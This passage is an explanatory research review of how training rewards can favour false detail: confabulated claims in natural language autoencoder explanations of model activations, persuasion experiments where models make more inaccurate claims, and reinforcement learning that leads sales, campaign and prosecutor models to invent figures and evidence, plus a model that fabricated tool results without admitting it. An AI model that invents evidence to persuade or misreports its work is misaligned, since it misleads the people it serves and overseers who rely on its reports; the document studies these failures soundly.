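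The scores for objects and attributes combine precision with coverage, so a caption that omits less can score higher even if it contains just as many false details. The hints can also be wrong. If similar beach photographs all show dogs, Re3Cap may suggest adding a dog that isn't in the target, and it may flag a true but unusual detail as a hallucination. Jia and colleagues note that the method depends on the size and quality of the collection it searches. If the collection is too small to contain relevant matches, training may differ little from ordinary reinforcement learning.

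## Why do trained explanations of a model's activations contain false details?

The retrieval models in the captioning experiments could compare a caption with the picture it described. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to describe the internal state of another language model for a reader that has only the description. These descriptions are often right about the general subject but wrong about the details.

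A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It contains information about the text so far and about what might come next, but in a form that people can't read.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for putting activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes an explanation a few paragraphs long, without seeing the text that the activation came from. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. The verbalizer then earns the reward

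r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, so the reward is zero for a perfect reconstruction and negative otherwise. The reconstructor trains at the same time, learning to get closer to h from the explanations it receives.

Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

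FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E means an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has one of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense when given an activation, so training starts with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both parts of the NLA train on activations paired with these guesses, which usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty for departing from the starting model helps keep the explanations readable.

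These explanations helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. But the explanations also contain confabulations, which are fluent, on-topic claims that the source text doesn't support. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, includes an explanation of a rhyming couplet about a man and a carrot. The explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the couplet.

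### How a false detail can earn reward

The reward has no term for truth. Like the minus-log measure of informativeness, it favours text that narrows down the possibilities, even if the text is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the source text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specifics. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, put the share of correct claims at 64% for themes, 28% for names and other entities, and 24% for details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation falsely claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty.

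The researchers then deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, but they suggest that a false detail on the right subject can help the reconstructor, in which case the reward favours including it.

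Suppose an activation comes from a passage about a Korean king, and the verbalizer can't recover the king's name from it. The rewards might be:

| Claim added to the explanation | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.40 |
| The passage is about Korean court history | −0.32 |
| The passage names a king, but the wrong one | −0.30 |
| The passage names the right king | −0.26 |

With these invented numbers, naming any king of the dynasty earns a higher reward than staying general, because even a wrong name points the reconstructor towards Korea, royalty and a particular person. The deletion experiment doesn't show whether this happens in practice, because it only tested removing each claim, not replacing it with a vaguer true one.

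Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasoned that if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training might reduce confabulation, but they saw no reduction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is because the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, rather than to whether it is true. On their account, true claims help most because they are usually the closest, and related false claims come next. This explains the order of the results well, but the results are noisy enough that other explanations are possible.

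### Do false claims become more common during training?

Anthropic's researchers found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. Graders could recover more facts about the text and the model's behaviour from them. The rate of false claims about the text remained substantial and roughly constant.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got less stable results when they repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A DeepSeek model split each explanation into claims and classified each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. One source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text was about a real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and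 "Tracy Ellzell". The invented surnames share letters with the real one, so the activation may have contained part of the spelling.

Lek and colleagues combined two measures into a confabulation index:

I(t) = ½ × [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)].

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, and D is the number of writing defects per explanation, such as repetition or self-contradiction. Both are relative to their values before reinforcement learning, so the index starts at 1. The index rose with the FVE in all three models, and the correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. In tests of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

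The flat and rising results could both be right. Anthropic's result comes from Claude models, which may recover more detail from an activation than the small open models can. The measures also differ. Anthropic's researchers counted claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted. For example, the claim that a passage comes from a travel blog could be unsupported without being false.

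Half of the index also measures writing quality, which Anthropic's researchers agree got worse. Writing defects per explanation rose by 0.71 to 1.00 and ended at around 1.5, so they roughly doubled or more. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level. Most of the rise in the index therefore seems to come from worse writing. A high correlation across stages of one training run is also weak evidence of causation, because any two things that increase during training will correlate.

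Zhang and Turner found a clearer decline on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of claims that were plausible given the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. They used a different judge and a smaller training set. Their judge gave no credit to nonsensical claims, so worse writing could also explain part of the drop.

In the open models, most claims were already unsupported before the reconstruction reward had any effect. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, 79% of the claims were implausible at that point, and the reward raised this to about 92%. The verbalizer's imitation of Claude's guesses probably explains much of the starting level. Claude can see the text when it writes these guesses, so they contain accurate names and quotations. The verbalizer has to produce similar text from a single activation, and it may learn to include names and quotations without being able to recover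 the right ones. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on facts the models didn't know.

### What the reward removes and what it leaves

If false details were useless for reconstruction, we might expect the reward to remove them. Zhang and Turner tested how well it removes useless text by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes contains no information about a particular activation.

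They then asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. The NLA trained from these guesses reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Reinforcement learning had raised that share from 0.08%, so it created only slight pressure towards plausible claims.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, a few accurate words may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses, and the false claims might be harmless filler. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about sports articles and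 another about recipes, the reconstructor can use the falsehood to identify the kind of text.

The second explanation doesn't require a secret code in the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But paraphrases preserve false claims, so the reconstructor may still use the content of those claims.

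### Identifying an activation without describing it accurately

An explanation can identify an activation without being accurate enough to separate true claims about it from false ones. Denamganaï tested both abilities on one of the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 real conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test picked the candidate whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation.

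The identification test compared the verbalizer's explanation of each conversation with eight explanations of other conversations. The matching explanation won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared the verbalizer's explanation with copies in which another model had changed one claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points across 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

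The reconstructor hardly reacted to the changed claims. Denamganaï measured how much each replacement increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation:

| Replacement for the original explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| The same explanation with one false claim | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase that keeps the meaning | 1.78° |
| An explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

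The penalty for harmless rewording was therefore about 30 times the penalty for a false claim. In terms of the bridge example, the expected penalty for a wrong detail is close to zero, so even a small benefit would make the detail worth including.

This is a small experiment on one trained NLA, and it tests only claims about facts that anyone could check in the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning. A more serious problem is that Denamganaï assumes the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted, though on different texts. Many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, in which case even a perfect judge of truth would do little better than chance. The 60.2% figure could therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims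 from false ones.

Some evidence suggests that it can. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without checking that the meaning changed, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time. It did slightly better against the false claims, but the difference is too uncertain to establish much.

### Claims about what the model is doing

False claims about the text are fairly easy to catch because a reader can check them against it. Researchers mainly want NLAs for claims they can't check this way, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested.

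Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward is least helpful for claims about a state's role. They imagine an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second describes its role. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, the second can be false without lowering the reward. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on how it changes the reconstruction, not on whether it is right about the state's role.

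Researchers can test an explanation by intervention, which means changing an internal state and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. In one experiment, Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the feature's role would probably have failed this test.

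In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own interventions, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation of the model's activation to describe even numbers as penalized, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affects its choice, but argue that the state needn't be a belief about rewards, because the edit could also work like a new instruction.

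Their argument shows that accurate reconstruction can't guarantee a true explanation, but only tests with known answers can establish how often explanations of a model's behaviour are false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built such a test by giving Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result and didn't admit it. Some explanations of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as made up. Transcripts without fabrication triggered this kind of finding only about 1% of the time. However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

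Explanations can also reveal facts that are missing from the model's answers. Qwen3-8B usually guessed when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. An explanation full of false details can therefore still be useful if the reader knows which parts to trust.

### Reading for themes and repeated claims

Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming important findings by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. In the Russian example, one mention of Russian could have been a confabulation, but repeated mentions throughout the prompt were harder to dismiss.

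Repeated claims don't independently confirm each other, though, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. It could make the same mistake each time. General claims may also recur more often than specific ones, in which case counting repetitions is partly another way of selecting general themes.

Šekrst and Geld object that the most important claims are the hardest to confirm by another method. Researchers can check a claim about Russian against the training data, but there is no record of a deployed model's hidden plans. Šekrst and Geld suggest publishing the error rate for checkable claims alongside each explanation, and marking claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

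### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. They point out that the usual reward can give no credit for a true but incomplete description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and it actually points right. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to output one direction. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, which averages 2. Without any explanation, the same output has four possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so "horizontal" gets no credit.

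Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a × h + b × ε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor uses the explanation to work out which part of x is noise, which amounts to recovering h. In one of their examples, the noisy copy lies between right and up, at (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling. Without the explanation, right has a probability of about 51% and up about 44%, so the best estimate falls between them and has a squared error of 0.44. "Horizontal" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to over 95% and cuts the error to about 0.01.

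The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ,

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ measures how strong the activation is relative to the noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about one bit more than an empty explanation. This is also its value on the minus-log scale, since it rules out half the cases.

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims and writing defects than ordinary training on all three models:

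| Model and reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy in classifying the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus, ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

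The last column shows how often a judge that saw only the explanation correctly answered questions about the text. The explanations stayed about as useful by this measure, but those for Qwen and Apertus became slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

Most claims were still unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level before reinforcement learning, so Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase that ordinary training causes. It may do this by rewarding vaguer true descriptions, which would reduce the incentive to name a king at random. Lek and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also caution that other differences between their training runs make it hard to attribute the result to the new reward alone, and that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording.

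### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing added a check of each explanation against the text. Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage and several possible continuations, then scored the explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. It was told to give high scores for specific, correct claims, give almost no credit for true but uninformative ones, and penalize invented details heavily. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

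When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. One passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting". That vagueness is sensible if the activation doesn't reveal which university it was, but otherwise it omits available information. Bazzani and Mossing didn't distinguish between these cases.

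The researchers got better results by training normally for 500 steps and adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while a rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most other tests showed no meaningful decline, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that they had added to the activations. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this training gives little direct reason to trust those claims. Lek and colleagues also warn that supervision based on the text could steer explanations away from what the activation contains.

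Denamganaï proposes, but hasn't tested, a training reward that requires a true account of an activation to score higher, by at least a fixed margin, than a matched version with one false claim. The alternatives are other descriptions of the same activation, rather than other pictures as in captioning, so a false claim counts directly against a description. This method requires knowing which account is true. For claims about the text, a judge can check the source, as Bazzani and Mossing's did. For claims about the model's plans, researchers would probably have to create the internal state themselves, for example by steering the model's activations, and then verify independently that they had succeeded.

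## Do persuasive models say more, and is more of it false?

A single false claim hardly changes the reconstructor's output in a natural language autoencoder. It may have just as little effect on a person arguing with a chatbot, because the chatbot can make claims much faster than anyone can check them. If a longer list of claims is more convincing, and listeners can't tell which ones are wrong, then rewarding persuasion also rewards unchecked detail.

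Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how persuasive models were and how much of what they said was true. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times, each time discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

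Every model was instructed to persuade and randomly assigned one of eight strategies. The "information" strategy was to use facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, listen carefully or appeal to the listener's moral values, and one was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

### Counting and checking the claims

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

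To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. This is good agreement, but the correlations would be just as high if GPT-4o were consistently harsher than the fact-checkers. All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was among the most accurate.

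The absolute rates seem less reliable than the comparisons. Two of the experiments used GPT-4.5 and the same set of issues. Excluding the information strategy, 70% of its claims counted as accurate in one and 82% in the other.

A low rating also doesn't prove fabrication, since an outdated figure or a misquoted study would score low too. And if the checker marks down obscure facts it can't find online, very specific arguments will look less accurate than they are.

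### More claims and lower accuracy

The information strategy was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. It also produced the most claims. Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested.

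The 0.30 isn't necessarily what one more claim would add to a given conversation, because the strategies differ in other ways. But the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's counting, since the pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the claim counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. In the last of the three experiments, the results for the other seven strategies and then for the information strategy were:

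| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The instruction's wording may explain part of the drop. It told models to focus on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. Facts that few people know are probably also rarer in training text, so the instruction pushed models towards the subjects their training covered least.

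The number of claims can't be the only cause of the errors, though. The older GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation with the information strategy, and 84% were accurate. The newer GPT-4o made slightly fewer claims with the other strategies, 9.4 per conversation, but only 78% were accurate.

In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the most likely cause is a change in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage of learning from text. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to show whether a reward for detail or for user approval was responsible.

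### Volume and error rate

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined every method that made models more persuasive. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive, given the language model, strategy and other settings. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average error rate gives a rough count of false claims:

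| Conversations | Claims | Share inaccurate | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive | 22.5 | 30.0% | 6.75 |

The most persuasive conversations therefore contained about 5.85 more false claims. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, the 16.9 extra claims would have added 16.9 × 0.16 = 2.7 false ones. The 14-point rise in the error rate, applied to all 22.5 claims, adds the other 22.5 × 0.14 = 3.15. By this calculation, saying more accounts for slightly less than half of the increase, and being wrong more often accounts for the rest.

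But most of the second part also depends on the number of claims. Raising the error rate to 30% in a conversation with only 5.6 claims would add 0.8 false ones. The remaining 2.4 appear only because the number of claims and the error rate both rose.

If the first 5.6 claims were instead as accurate as before, then 5.85 of the 16.9 extra claims were false, or 35%, more than twice the original rate. A model could produce this pattern by stating its most reliable claims first and then running out of them, or by replacing safe claims with riskier ones. The choice of model also matters, because the most persuasive conversations probably came largely from the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were less accurate than the older GPT-4o under every strategy.

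### Selecting the most persuasive replies

Most of these comparisons involve instructions, which don't change a model's weights. To see what optimising for persuasion does, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a conversation would change someone's mind. At each turn, best-of-n selection then picked the highest-scoring of 12 or more replies, regardless of whether it was true.

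For two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, selection by a reward model added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better arguments or more convincing wording.

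When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. Many of those conversations came from the older GPT-4o, so the Llama models were probably imitating a more accurate model.

Selection had less effect on the commercial models, adding 0.80 points of persuasion in the last experiment. It can only choose among replies that a model already writes, and these models' replies to the same message may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Training that changes the weights could have a larger effect, and other researchers have tried this with simulated audiences.

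### Do false claims persuade?

Persuasive text might contain more false claims for two reasons. False claims might be more convincing than true ones, because a model can invent a statistic to fit its argument. Or they might be a by-product of making more claims overall.

One group of participants talked to the larger Llama model when it was instructed to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information strategy. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to +0.3).

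This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. About 73% of its claims were still accurate, so even a conversation with 20 claims would have contained, on average, only 0.5 more false claims than usual. The result suggests that asking for fabrication doesn't help much, but a well-chosen fabrication might still work.

The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims but different numbers of false ones. Having more false claims was not associated with significantly more persuasion in any of the four sets of conversations, and it was associated with significantly less in two. In the last experiment, an extra claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion if it was true, but only about 0.01 points more if it was false.

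With the information strategy, Grok-3 made 35 claims, of which about 16 were accurate. GPT-4.5 made roughly as many accurate claims but about 13 fewer false ones, and it was 3.7 points more persuasive. The two models differ in many other ways, but Grok-3's extra false claims brought no visible benefit.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the by-product explanation. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, then among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims should have been more persuasive. Instead, persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims, and models make more errors when they try to make more of them.

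But a false claim that arises as a by-product can still earn reward if it persuades better than saying nothing. Judging by the figures from the last experiment, this gain is near zero, but later work with newer models suggests it can be larger.

### Limiting how much a model can say

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all using the information strategy on political issues. The strongest human group was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for AI.

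A debater's average reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. For a second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI models write at human speed and length. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and adjusted the requested length daily until the average was close to the debaters'. Meanwhile, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

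| Persuader in the second experiment | Words per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | – |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | −4.1 points |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, in almost the same number of turns. Participants rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was, and how well the AI understood them, fell by about half as much.

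This is stronger evidence that saying more causes persuasion than the earlier comparison between strategies, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted AI and kept its instructions otherwise similar. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of replies, and a slow reply gives people time to think of objections. When the researchers considered claims and words together, persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims.

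Claims don't explain everything, however. The debaters made only four or five per conversation after coaching, yet they matched an AI that made 12.

Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion than the one before. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.2-point difference, and persuasion rises with the logarithm of that number, as the researchers modelled it, then the thirteenth claim in a conversation adds about 0.3 points and the thirty-seventh about 0.1. Even a small penalty for errors could then outweigh the gain from another claim while the model still has reliable facts left.

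### Whether listeners notice

In the 2026 experiments, participants almost never penalized false claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 result, in which false claims added almost nothing. The 2025 models may have made errors that were easier to recognise, or the less accurate models may have been less persuasive for other reasons. With only 13 groups, the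 gap between 89% and 75% could also be largely due to one or two models.

If the newer result is right, a reward based on how much these participants changed their opinions would hardly depend on whether the model's claims were true. Training a model on that reward would then reinforce false claims, even though nobody had asked for them.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that, under the same instruction to provide information, some of the 2026 models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A model can therefore make many claims without an unusually high error rate, and its accuracy probably depends on its knowledge and how its developer trained it.

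People are harder to mislead when they already know something about the question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz that included trivia, visual illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and a partner argued for one of them. When the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people chose its answer 89% of the time if that answer was right and 46% if it was wrong. For human partners, who earned money for persuading people, the figures were 85% and 35%.

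Some of these people would have chosen the same answer without any argument, so the gap between 89% and 46% partly reflects what they already knew. Arguing for the truth was still much easier, which gives a persuader some incentive to be accurate. Claude's influence also declined over the ten questions, while the human partners' influence didn't. Participants in the political conversations had less protection, because someone who had never seen a figure on housing costs or hospital waiting times had nothing to compare it with.

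## Does reinforcement learning for persuasion teach models to invent evidence?

Training a model to persuade takes thousands of audience reactions, so researchers have used other language models to simulate customers, voters or jurors.

### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

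One training method, rejection fine-tuning, selected whichever of two versions most characters preferred (best-of-n with n = 2) and trained the model on it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

Both methods usually made the models more popular. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's posts in 57.5% of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems, and flagged these shares:

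| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsupported numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

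El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. On 1,024 test articles, that is about 17 posts rising to about 49. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the number with unsupported figures fell from about 80 to 57. The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in election disinformation, although the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen.

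They count any number or statistic that isn't in the source as disinformation. This measures invented detail fairly directly, though it misses invented names and would count a correct figure from elsewhere. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta. The untrained model gave no figure, the model trained by rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the one trained with text feedback gave 80. A pitch for a smartwatch case similarly went from not mentioning the material to "high-quality materials" and then to "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description.

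The increases are small enough for errors in the checking to matter. When El and Zou reviewed ten posts that GPT-4o had passed, one contained an unsupported number. If that rate were typical, GPT-4o would be missing more such posts than it found, but ten posts are too few to tell.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models usually gained even more popularity, but the number of unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, so a model can evidently learn to please these audiences without inventing figures.

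When 38 people compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. But at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading, so most of their appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation.

### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

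Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They trained models to prosecute historical criminal cases, using a dataset from Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. The dataset divides trial records from London's Old Bailey court, from 1674 to 1913, into separate pieces of evidence, so a checker can compare every claim by the prosecutor with a fixed list of the evidence in that case.

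The prosecutor, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, makes three speeches of about 500 words. After each speech a larger Qwen model, playing the juror, reports its probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third speech, and r_f is a score for using the required format. Some jurors are neutral and start at 0.5. Others are stubborn, start at 0.1 and demand overwhelming proof. If the prosecutor moves a stubborn juror to 0.9, it earns 0.8 plus the format score, whether or not the defendant was guilty.

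The prosecutor is told to "Be honest about what you present." The juror can't see the evidence list and is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true. In terms of the bridge example, the chance of catching an error is close to zero by design.

Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and tested it on 100 other cases. With a stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so after training both models left it about 96% sure on average. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six over the same training.

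This count is conservative because it includes only claims that introduced a named person, object, document, date or number found nowhere in the evidence or the case background. It excludes exaggerations and unjustified conclusions. A few of the claims might be true, since the original trial records contain more than the lists do, but the examples suggest this is rare.

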